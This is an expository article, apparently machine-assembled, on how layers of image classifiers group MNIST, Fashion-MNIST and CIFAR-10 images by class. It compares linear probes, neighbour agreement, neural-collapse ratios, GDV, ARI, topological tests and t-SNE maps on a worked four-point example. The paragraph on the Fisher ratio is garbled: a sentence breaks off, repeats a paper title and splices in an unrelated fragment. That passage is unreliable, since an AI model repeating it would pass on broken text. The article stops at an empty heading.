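# How Class Structure Emerges Across the Hidden Layers of Image Classifiers

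## Layers, activations and classes in small image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure gradually adjusts the constants in this arithmetic until the program's answers match the correct labels on many thousands of example images. In a feedforward network, the calculation runs in one direction, from the pixels through hidden layers to the output, and each hidden layer turns the image into a new list of numbers.

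Two photographs of cats can differ at almost every pixel, but a well-trained network usually produces similar activations for them in its last hidden layer. Researchers have tried to find out at which layer the activations for images of the same class become similar and what causes this, often using networks small enough for a person to inspect every unit.

### The three datasets

Much of this work uses the same three public image collections. The oldest is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe how they built it from black-and-white scans gathered by NIST, the US standards institute. Half the scans came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it by its centre of mass in a frame of 28 by 28. The test images, which experimenters hold back to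 measure how well a network classifies digits it was not trained on, come from different writers than the training images.

The scaling and centring affect how images group by class. Two 7s written by different people cover many of the same pixels even before a network processes them, because the makers of the dataset removed most differences in size and position. LeCun and colleagues note that methods which compare images directly make fewer errors when the digits are centred by their outer edges instead of by centre of mass.

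Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced *Fashion-MNIST*, a harder dataset in the same format as MNIST, so that anyone could switch to it by changing one web address. Its images are small greyscale versions of product photographs from the online shop Zalando, labelled by the company's fashion experts. Pullovers, coats and shirts have similar outlines at this size, which is one reason to expect classifiers to confuse them more often than digits.

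CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs made by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. According to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, its classes never overlap. Pickup trucks, for instance, count as neither automobiles nor trucks and do not appear. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image contains 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers.

| Dataset | Image | Numbers per image | Training / test images | Classes |
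|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 60,000 / 10,000 | digits 0 to 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 60,000 / 10,000 | T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag, ankle boot |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 / 10,000 | airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck |

The difference in difficulty appears in quite simple networks. Xiao and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units, and it correctly classified about 97% of the MNIST test digits but only 87.1% of the Fashion-MNIST clothes. On CIFAR-10, an early baseline in Krizhevsky's list correctly classified 82% of the test photographs when trained only on the original images, even though it was a convolutional network, a type better suited to photographs.

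### One digit through a multilayer perceptron

The simplest network in these experiments is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. For example, an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units each might be given an image of a handwritten 7.

The network receives the digit as one list of 784 pixel values, without their arrangement in rows and columns. The values run from 0 for the blank background to 255 for full ink, though experimenters usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. Each unit in the first hidden layer has its own 784 weights, one per pixel, and a constant called its bias. The unit multiplies every pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with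 0, so 2.3 stays 2.3 and −0.7 becomes 0. ReLU is popular largely because of how it behaves in training. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that its slope is either 0 or 1, so the training signal either stops at a unit or passes through undiminished.

For a whole layer at once, the calculation fits in two lines, which follow the notation of Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks*, with a layer number $\ell$ added:

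$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}$$

$$h^{(\ell)} = \max(0,\ z^{(\ell)})$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the list of pixels, $W^{(\ell)}$ is a table with one row of weights for each unit in layer $\ell$, $b^{(\ell)}$ holds the biases, and the maximum applies to each unit separately. The list $h^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's activation vector for this image, which contains the output values of all its units. For the 7, the first hidden layer produces a vector of 100 numbers, many of them 0. The second hidden layer takes those 100 numbers and produces another 100.

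The output layer has ten units, one per digit. It computes weighted sums as the earlier layers do but does not apply the ReLU. The softmax function then converts the ten resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. The first layer has 78,500 constants, the second has 10,100 and the output layer has 1,010.

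Without the ReLU, the three layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Any rearrangement of the images that a single linear formula cannot produce therefore depends on units switching off for some images and staying on for others.

Torralba and colleagues also distinguish weights and biases, which depend on the entire training set and stay fixed after training, from activations, which depend on the image being processed. Class grouping is a property of the activations, although the weights produce it.

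Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) point out in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* that in a plain feedforward network, the activations of one layer fully determine those of every later layer. The second hidden layer, for example, receives the first layer's activations but not the pixels. A later layer therefore cannot add information about an image's class and can only discard or rearrange what it receives. Whatever distinguishes a 4 from a 9 in the last hidden layer was already present in the image, in a less convenient form.

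A convolutional layer works like a layer of an MLP, with two restrictions. Each unit receives only a small patch of the image, perhaps 5 by 5 pixels, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer responds to a given local feature, such as a vertical edge, wherever it occurs. The output is a stack of maps, or channels, one for each set of shared weights, and each map keeps the two-dimensional layout of the image. Fleuret notes in *Looking at activations* that these stacks can be much larger than the image. In his version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for digits, the 784 pixels become as many as 18,000 activations. To compare such a layer with a layer of an MLP, an experimenter can join the maps into one long activation vector.

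### Images as points, classes as clouds

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, the 100 numbers of an activation vector fix a point in a space of 100 dimensions, the activation space of that layer. Each image is one point there, and two images are close together if their vectors differ little from unit to unit. The images of one class form a cloud of points. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, writes the cloud of class $c$ at layer $\ell$ as

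$$X_c^{(\ell)} = \{\, f_\ell(x) : \text{label}(x) = c \,\}$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector that image $x$ produces at that layer. The MNIST test set thus gives ten clouds of roughly a thousand points each, and it gives them afresh at every layer, since each layer has a space of its own.

In this view, a layer moves points. In *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, Torralba, Isola and Freeman describe the linear step as stretching and squashing the whole data distribution, and the ReLU step as pressing it against the edges of the region where no coordinate is negative. Only $1/2^N$ of an $N$-dimensional space has all its coordinates above zero. With 100 units that is less than one part in $10^{30}$, so nearly every point will have some zeros after the ReLU unless training has shifted the points toward that region.

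A classifier for two classes should map every image of one class to the output point (1, 0) and every image of the other to (0, 1), and training penalises deviations from these targets. A network that met them exactly would group the images perfectly by class at its output. Standard training sets no such targets for the hidden layers, so how far they group the images has to be measured.

A space of 100 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so researchers often map it onto two dimensions with a method such as t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours close. Fleuret drew such maps for two networks. For MNIST, clusters of digits were visible in the raw pixels, and deeper layers pushed the classes further apart. For CIFAR-10, the raw pixels showed no clusters, and the classes separated gradually over the 66 layers of a much deeper network. These maps are suggestive, but t-SNE is designed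 to preserve little besides neighbours, so a clean map is poor evidence of the distance between two clusters or the shape of the boundary between them.

### Four meanings of "grouped by class"

The claim that a layer groups images by class could mean at least four different things, and a layer can satisfy one of them but not another.

It could mean that a flat boundary divides the classes. On a sheet of paper a flat boundary is a straight line, in a room it is a plane, and the idea carries over to any number of dimensions. Classes that such boundaries can divide are linearly separable. This is the one meaning that the design of the network forces on it. The output layer prefers 4 to 9 when

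$$(w_4 - w_9)\cdot h + (b_4 - b_9) > 0$$

where $h$ is the activation vector of the last hidden layer, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the two output units. The points at which the left side is exactly zero form a flat boundary. A network that classifies its images correctly must therefore have made the classes linearly separable by its last hidden layer, and *Origami in N dimensions* (2022) takes this requirement as its starting point for asking how the earlier layers meet it. Separability in this sense can come cheap, however. When there are no more images than dimensions, a flat boundary will almost always exist, even for labels assigned at random, and for this reason the informative test is whether the boundary also works on new images.

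On a second reading, the images closest to a given image share its class. This can fail even where a flat boundary exists. For example, suppose two classes form parallel rows of dots one centimetre apart, with the rows lined up and the dots in each row two centimetres apart. A straight line divides the rows, yet every dot's nearest neighbour is in the other row. Conversely, when one class forms a ring around another, each dot's nearest neighbours share its class, but no straight line separates the two classes. Majhi makes the same distinction for real activations: whether a flat boundary exists does not determine whether two clouds overlap, or vice versa.

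These two readings already differ on the datasets' raw pixels. On unprocessed MNIST digits, LeCun and colleagues list a linear classifier that gets 12.0% of the test images wrong, whereas nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the nearest training images, get 5.0% wrong in one version and 3.09% in another. Neighbours in pixel space therefore predict a digit's class better than flat boundaries do. This advantage nearly disappears on Fashion-MNIST, where the best nearest-neighbour classifier that Xiao and colleagues tried was right 85.4% of the time, against 84.2% for the best version of logistic regression, a standard linear method.

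Grouping could also mean that images lie close to their class mean, the average activation vector of all images of the class, relative to the distances between class means. If every image lies within a quarter of the shortest distance between any two means of its own class mean, then two images of the same class are always nearer to each other than to any image of another class, and a flat boundary halfway between two means separates their classes. Images this close to their class means therefore guarantee both separability and agreeing neighbours, but neither of those guarantees that images lie close to their class mean, and the ring and the class inside it have the same mean.

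The remaining possibility is to ignore the size of the activations and consider only which units are active. Davel and colleagues reduce each image's activation vector to an on/off pattern, with a one for each unit whose output is above zero and a zero for every other unit. A layer groups a class in this sense when all images of the class share one pattern, and the grouping tells classes apart only if other classes have different patterns. Such agreement is not automatic, since 100 units allow about $10^{30}$ patterns. It also has little to do with distance. The vectors (0.1, 3.0, 0) and (5.0, 0.2, 0) are far apart but have the same pattern, while (0.01, 2.0, 0) and (0, 2.0, 0) almost coincide but have different ones. The layer applies the same linear formula to all images that share a pattern, because the same units are on for each of them.

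### Where each kind of grouping begins

Asking when class structure emerges therefore means asking four questions about the layer at which each kind of grouping first holds and whether it holds for new images as well as training images. The answers can differ. Davel and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The networks had nearly one on/off pattern per image in their first two layers and, if they were deep and wide enough, nearly one per class in their last layer.

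The significance of classes becoming grouped in an early or late layer depends on the kind of grouping. If flat boundaries already divide the classes well at the second of ten hidden layers, an output layer attached there could classify most images correctly, and the eight later layers would need some other explanation. Agreement among neighbours in the first layer may reflect the dataset more than learning, as the raw MNIST digits suggest, so any layer's figure needs a comparison with the pixels and with the same network before training. If each class forms a tight cloud around its mean, a single typical vector could reasonably represent the whole class. Shared on/off patterns would let an observer identify the class from which units are active, without knowing how active they are.

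A layer may also group images neatly in one of these ways without the later layers relying on that grouping. The output depends on particular weighted sums of the activations, which the measured grouping may not affect. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

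## Measuring how strongly a layer groups images by class

Each sense of "grouped by class" has its own measures, and these can place the emergence of the classes at different layers. For example, consider a network small enough to check by hand, whose input images have only two pixels, $x$ and $y$. Class A consists of the images (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square.

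The network has two hidden layers. The four units of layer 1 compute ReLU($x+y$), ReLU($-x-y$), ReLU($x-y$) and ReLU($-x+y$). In layer 2, one unit adds the first two of these outputs and the other adds the last two.

| Class | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| A | (−1, −1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 2) |

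At the input, both class means lie at (0, 0). At layer 1, each image activates its own unit, and any two images are $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ apart, whether or not they share a class. At layer 2, all images in a class map to the same point.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that an experimenter trains on one layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. From an activation vector $h$ it computes

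$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

and its accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class has the highest probability. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Finding the best $W$ and $b$ is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

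At the input, no straight line classifies more than three of the four images correctly. Standard training does worse, because the square's symmetry drives the probe's weights to zero, so the probe gives both classes probability ½ everywhere. At layer 1, the flat boundary $h_1 + h_2 = h_3 + h_4$ classifies all four correctly.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a step of weighted sums and biases leaves linear separability unchanged if it is injective, meaning it never sends two different points to the same place. Layer 1's weighted sums are injective. They turn (1, 1) into (2, −2, 0, 0) and (−1, −1) into (−2, 2, 0, 0), and both class means stay at zero. The classes become linearly separable only when the ReLU replaces the negative sums with 0.

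Layer 2 merges each class into one point using only addition. A probe at layer 1 can compute the same sums, so this merging cannot improve on the best flat boundary for the same four images. A linear step may therefore pull a class together completely without changing the probe's accuracy on those images.

The perfect score at layer 1 means little, because the layer has as many dimensions as there are images, so a flat boundary would exist for any labelling. Suppose we hold out (1, 1) and train the probe on the other three images. Only (1, 1) activates the unit ReLU($x+y$), so training never changes the probe's weight on that unit. If that weight started at zero, the prediction for (1, 1) depends only on the bias, which favours B because two of the three training images are in B. The probe therefore misclassifies (1, 1), and the same happens with each of the other images when it is held out.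 At layer 2 the probe classifies all four correctly, because each held-out image coincides with a training image of the same class.

Alain and Bengio prefer a probe's error on held-out images to its error on training images because the probe can overfit. The risk grows with the number of activations, and the first layers of Inception v3, a large convolutional network, have a few million. To reduce this risk, Alain and Bengio suggest giving the probe a fixed random subset of the activations, projecting the activations to fewer dimensions, or pooling each channel over the image. Each method changes the probe's input, so accuracies from two layers reduced in different ways are only roughly comparable.

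Accuracy also treats all classes alike. To measure how well a flat boundary can isolate one particular class, Wei and colleagues define

$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H \supseteq A} |B \cap H|$$

where $H$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary, $A$ is the set of images of the chosen class, all of which must lie in $H$, and $B$ is the set of other images. The value is 1 when no other image has to share that side. In the example it rises from ½ at the input to 1 at both hidden layers. Swapping the two classes can change the value when their clouds have different shapes.

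### Nearest neighbours and nearest class means

Nearest-neighbour agreement is the average share of an image's $k$ closest images that have its label:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{NN}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_i]$$

For ten classes of equal size, random labels would give about 10%. The measure needs no training and makes no assumption about the shape of a class, so a class split into several clumps can score 100%.

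With $k = 1$, agreement at the input is zero, since each image lies 2 units from both images of the other class and 2.83 from the other image of its own. At layer 2 agreement is complete. At layer 1 it is undefined, because every image has three equally close neighbours. Choosing among them at random would give an agreement of one third on average, though in a real program the choice might depend on rounding error. Hidden layers rarely produce exact ties, but distances in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equal, and agreement can then depend on very small differences.

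Nearest-class-mean accuracy comes from a simpler rule, which assigns each image to the class whose mean $\mu_c$ is closest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$$

At the input this rule fails because the two class means are the same. At layer 1 the means are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The image (2, 0, 0, 0) is 1.41 from its own class mean and 2.45 from the other, and the other three images have the same two distances. The rule therefore classifies all four correctly, even though no image is closer to its classmate than to an image of the other class. As with the probe, this success disappears when each image is left out of its own class mean.

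This rule separates two classes with a flat boundary halfway between their means, so it can never beat the best flat boundary on the same images, and it can do much worse. For example, a flat boundary may easily separate two long, thin, parallel clouds of points, but if their means are displaced along the clouds' length, the halfway boundary cuts across both clouds.

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant that compares the class with the nearest mean to the class the network predicts, instead of the correct label. A mismatch of zero means that the nearest-mean rule, applied at that layer, reproduces all the network's predictions, including any mistakes.

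### Variability within and between classes

Neural collapse is a state that a network can approach when training continues after it already classifies every training image correctly. One of its four signs, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, call variability collapse, is that the last layer's activation vectors converge to their class means. To track this layer by layer, researchers compare two quantities, the spread of images around their class means and the spread of the class means around the overall mean $\mu_G$:

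$$\Sigma_W = \text{average}\,(h - \mu_c)(h - \mu_c)^T, \qquad \Sigma_B = \text{average}\,(\mu_c - \mu_G)(\mu_c - \mu_G)^T$$

$\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are tables of variances and covariances, and the trace of each, the sum along its diagonal, is an average squared distance. The plain ratio $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\text{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$ is 2/0 at the input, which is infinite, then 2/1 at layer 1 and 0/2 at layer 2. Unlike accuracy, it changes at both steps of the network.

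Turned upside down, with the separation of the means on top, the comparison becomes the Fisher ratio. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* points out that a network can increase this ratio by moving the class means apart or by *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020)

The main method concentrates each class around its mean while the means stay apart. An experimenter cannot tell from the ratio alone which of the two has happened.

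The version that Parker and colleagues compute behaves differently. For $C$ classes it is

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_B^{+}\,\Sigma_W\right)$$

where $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. In the four-point example this formula gives 0 at the input, at layer 1 and at layer 2. The pseudo-inverse counts within-class spread only along directions in which the class means differ. At the input the means do not differ at all, so nothing counts. At layer 1 the two images of a class differ from each other only in directions at right angles to the line between the means.

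The same restriction applies to real networks. The means of ten classes differ along at most nine directions, but each hidden layer of the MLP that Parker and colleagues trained has 4,096 units. A low value therefore shows that classes have little spread in the directions that distinguish their means. A class may still be widely spread in thousands of other directions, so the plain ratio is worth reporting as well.

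The result depends as much on which images are measured as on the formula. Parker and colleagues measured training images, for which collapse is easiest to reach. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, whose collapse on CIFAR-10 training images did not carry over to test images. It also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training images coincided with worse test performance.

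### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, wanted one number that would be comparable between layers of different widths. Their generalized discrimination value (GDV) begins by rescaling each unit separately. From a unit's activation for image $n$ it subtracts the unit's mean over all images, then divides by the unit's standard deviation and halves the result:

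$$s_{n,d} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{h_{n,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

It then takes the average distance between images of the same class and subtracts the average distance between images of different classes, giving every class and every pair of classes equal weight. Finally it divides by the square root of the number of units $D$:

$$\text{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\bar{d}_{\text{within}} - \bar{d}_{\text{between}}\right)$$

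More negative values mean stronger grouping, and randomly shuffled labels give about 0. Schilling and colleagues obtained −0.72 for two round clouds of points centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.2, and −0.14 when the standard deviation was 1.

The four-point network starts with a GDV of +0.29, because images of the same class are further apart than images of different classes. Layer 1 has a GDV of exactly 0, as if the labels were random, although a flat boundary already separates the classes there. Layer 2 has a GDV of −1.

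Schilling and colleagues give −1 as the value for perfect separation and describe the measure as independent of the number of classes. The formula does not quite bear this out. Rescaling fixes the total variance, and from this it follows that the lowest possible GDV for $L$ classes of equal size is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{L}{2(L-1)}}$$

The lowest possible generalized discrimination value (GDV) is −1 for two classes but only about −0.75 for ten. A GDV of −0.7 would therefore be close to the limit on MNIST, which has ten classes, but well short of it on a dataset with two.

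Rescaling also gives a unit that fires weakly for a handful of images the same variance as one that distinguishes half the classes. A unit that never fires has a standard deviation of zero, so the experimenter must leave it out. Injective linear steps can change the GDV, although they don't affect the probe's result. When Schilling and colleagues applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial datasets, the GDV changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction, with a slight average increase.

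They prefer the GDV to classification accuracy partly because measuring accuracy at a hidden layer requires training an additional classifier, which they believe distorts the network. This objection does not apply to a probe trained on a frozen network, because the training does not change the network. However, a probe's accuracy depends on how the experimenter trained it, and the GDV avoids this problem.

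### Clusters found without labels

Another approach is to hide the labels, let an algorithm sort the activation vectors into clusters, and count how often the clusters match the classes. The usual score for the match is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which works with pairs of images:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}$$

$S$ is the number of image pairs that share both a cluster and a class. $E$ is the number expected if images were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes, and $M$ is the average of the number of same-cluster pairs and the number of same-class pairs. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

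K-means, a common clustering algorithm, searches for a given number of clusters whose points lie as close as possible to their cluster mean. With two clusters at the input, it pairs neighbouring corners of the square, so each cluster contains one image of each class. Of the six possible pairs of images, two share a class and two share a cluster, but none share both. This gives $E = 2 \times 2/6 = 2/3$, $M = 2$ and $S = 0$, so the ARI is −0.5. At layer 1, every split into two clusters is equally good, and choosing one at random gives an average ARI of 0. At layer 2, the ARI is 1.

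The ARI can be low even when every cluster contains images from only one class. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, found two groups of bags, one with handles standing well clear of the bag and one without. A clustering algorithm that separated these groups would get a lower ARI, even if both clusters contained only bags. If two large classes each consist of two equal clusters, and the algorithm finds all four without error, the ARI is only about 0.5.

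The result also depends on the algorithm and, for k-means, on the number of clusters requested. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, avoids choosing that number. He estimates how densely the points lie around each image, finds the peaks of this density, discards those that random fluctuations could explain, and assigns the other points to the remaining peaks.

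### One network, several dates of emergence

| Measure | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best flat boundary, same four images | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Linear probe, each image held out in turn | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Nearest class mean, same four images | tie | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Nearest neighbour has the same class | 0 of 4 | tie | 4 of 4 |
| Within-class / between-class variability | infinite | 2 | 0 |
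| The same with the pseudo-inverse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GDV | +0.29 | 0 | −1 |
| ARI of two k-means clusters | −0.5 | 0 on average | 1 |
| Different on/off patterns per class | none defined | 2 | 1 |

The classes appear to emerge at layer 1 when measured by flat boundaries or class means, and at layer 2 when measured by neighbours, clusters, the GDV or the number of on/off patterns per class. Layer perplexity generalises this pattern count to classes whose images use some patterns more often than others. The plain variability ratio improves at both layers, while the pseudo-inverse version never changes.

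Such disagreements also occur in trained networks. Majhi measured a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. Between its sixth block and its last hidden representation, the share of an image's five nearest neighbours that belonged to the other class of a pair fell from 0.13 to 0.09, and the Fisher ratio rose from 2.6 to 4.2. Both changes indicate better grouping, but a measure of how much the class clouds overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.39 between the same two layers, which indicates worse grouping.

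### A test for overlapping classes

That measure of overlap comes with a statistical test, which experimenters seldom apply to the other scores. To compare two classes at one layer, Majhi takes 200 images of each and projects their activation vectors onto five dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. He then places a ball of radius $r$ around every point and gradually increases $r$. The overlap at each radius is the region covered by the balls of both classes.

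For each radius he computes the overlap's Euler characteristic, $\Delta\chi(r)$. In two dimensions this is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, and in higher dimensions it also includes counts of higher-dimensional holes, with alternating signs. He adds up its absolute value over all radii to get a total, $\int |\Delta\chi(r)|\,dr$. He then shuffles the class labels 199 times, recalculates the total each time, and divides the true total by the average of the shuffled ones. The result, called the interaction quotient, is around 1 if the classes are as mixed as random groups and approaches 0 as they separate. If the true total is lower than nearly all the shuffled totals, the pair passes the test for separation.

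This procedure would miss a ring-shaped overlap, which has one piece and one hole and therefore an Euler characteristic of 0, the same as no overlap. Majhi therefore also finds the radius at which balls of different classes first touch, which is half the smallest distance between the classes, and withholds the certificate if the total stays at zero just beyond that radius.

On raw MNIST pixels, the test certified all 45 pairs of digits as separated. The quotient was highest for 4 and 9 (0.61), followed by 3 and 8 (0.40), and lowest for 0 and 1 (0.05). This order largely matched how often a simple classifier confused each pair, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Counting nearest neighbours of the wrong class did slightly better, at 0.86, so the quotient is unnecessary for ranking pairs alone.

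When Majhi describes two classes as still entangled, he means that their quotient is high compared with other pairs or layers. The test for more overlap than chance was not positive for any pair of digits. Certified pairs can have quotients as high as 0.9, so two certified clouds can still overlap. The projection can bring points closer together but never move them apart, so some of the apparent overlap may be absent from the full activation space.

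Majhi's work also shows that the raw total can mislead when compared across stages of training. The total has units of length, so it grows when activations grow. In 12,375 comparisons between stages, it produced 5,633 significant changes. Those in the first pass through the training images all wrongly pointed away from separation, because the activations were spreading out. After dividing the total by a length scale, Majhi found 2,707 significant changes, and those in the first pass pointed toward separation.

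### What t-SNE and UMAP pictures can mislead about

Maps in two dimensions are the most familiar evidence of class grouping, and they are the hardest to read quantitatively. t-SNE, the method behind Fleuret's maps, begins by turning distances from image $i$ into probabilities that each other image $j$ is its neighbour:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

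t-SNE sets $\sigma_i$ separately for each image, so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, which is unrelated to on/off patterns. t-SNE then gives each pair of points in the plane a score proportional to $1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)$, and moves the points until these scores match those between the images as closely as possible.

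The size of a cluster on the map is unreliable because t-SNE sets a separate $\sigma_i$ for each image. Suppose two distant groups have the same shape and number of images, but one is ten times as wide. t-SNE uses a $\sigma_i$ ten times as large in the wide group, so the neighbour probabilities are the same in both groups and give no basis for drawing them at different sizes.

Gaps between clusters are misleading for another reason. Adding a constant $C$ to all squared distances multiplies every term in the formula, above and below the line, by the same factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this fact to construct impostor datasets, in which all points are almost equally far apart but which have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps as the original. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which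 for one point is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the four-point network the average score is −0.29, 0 and 1 at the three stages. Bergam and colleagues prove that a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1, however small.

Layer 1 of the example is an extreme case because its points are exactly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and got very different t-SNE maps depending on the change. When points are nearly equidistant, a map with clear clusters and one with none can both be consistent with t-SNE's objective.

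The impostor datasets keep the order of each point's neighbours, so a well-clustered map is better evidence that images have neighbours of their own class than that the classes are far apart. Earlier theoretical work, which Bergam and colleagues cite, established that t-SNE displays clusters when the data contain round, well-separated ones, but a map with clusters doesn't establish that the data contain such clusters.

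A t-SNE map can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed them as two clusters. When they added a single point at the overall mean, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters vanished from the map. No t-SNE map can place one point very far from all the rest, so an outlier, such as an image with highly unusual activations, may look like an ordinary member of a cluster.

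The positions of clusters in a t-SNE map also depend partly on chance. Hoyt and Owen ran t-SNE on successive layers of two image classifiers with the same random seed each time, because the seed can strongly influence where a well-separated cluster appears and how it is rotated. They expect the relative position of clusters that touch or overlap to be more stable. Adding new images changes the whole t-SNE map, whereas PCA gives the same projection every time and can place new images on an existing one. In their CIFAR-10 plots, however, vehicle classes overlapped when PCA projected all ten classes onto two directions, and were easier to tell apart in a projection fitted to the vehicle classes alone.

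UMAP, a related method that also arranges points according to their neighbours, has similar problems. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, it drew much the same clusters for real single-cell data and for a nearly equidistant impostor dataset, though it placed them differently. It was just as unstable as t-SNE on nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted the plot less than with t-SNE, but adding several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. These findings are observations on a few datasets, not proofs like those for t-SNE.

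A map is still useful for suggesting what to check. Hoyt and Owen noticed the two groups of bags on a t-SNE map and then confirmed the difference by looking at the images. Similarly, if two classes seem to separate between one layer and the next, the experimenter can compute neighbour agreement or the GDV from the original activation vectors rather than from positions on the map.

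## How much class structure the first layers have, and where it comes from

Images of the same class can appear grouped at the first hidden layer for three reasons. They may already be grouped in the raw pixels, the layer's random starting weights may group them, or training may have changed the weights so that they group them. To tell these apart, one can apply the same measure of grouping to the raw images (the pixel baseline) and to the same network before training (the untrained baseline).

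### Grouping in the raw pixels

Simple classifiers can correctly label most MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images from raw pixels. On unprocessed digits, the nearest-neighbour classifiers that LeCun and colleagues list are all at least 95% accurate, and their linear classifier is 88% accurate. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, both kinds of classifier were roughly 85% accurate on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST.

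CIFAR-10 is very different. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, measured how well each pair of classes separates, first in the pixels and then at every layer of a small convolutional network. They took 1,000 images from each of two classes and joined all 2,000 points into a minimal spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects every point with the least total length. This tree includes the link from each image to its nearest neighbour. They then counted the links $S$ that join images of different classes and computed

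$$\mathcal{H} = 1 - S\,\frac{n+m}{2nm}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of images in the two classes. This Henze-Penrose (HP) statistic is near 0 when the classes are thoroughly mixed and near 1 when they are well separated. With 1,000 images per class it is simply $1 - S/1000$.

On raw pixels, all 45 pairs of digits scored between 0.9 and 1.0, so at most about 100 of the 1,999 links in any tree crossed between classes. The digits 4 and 9 scored lowest, and Majhi's test also ranked them as the most entangled pair. CIFAR-10 pairs ranged from 0.05, which means about 950 crossing links, to 0.8, which means about 200. Random labels would give about 1,000. Cats and dogs scored near the bottom, as did birds and deer, while ships and frogs were the best-separated pair.

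The HP statistic depends on neighbours, so it does not measure how well a linear classifier would do on CIFAR-10 pixels. Each value also covers only two classes. Finding the right class among ten is harder, because an image's nearest neighbour can come from any of nine wrong classes.

### Linear probes on an untrained network

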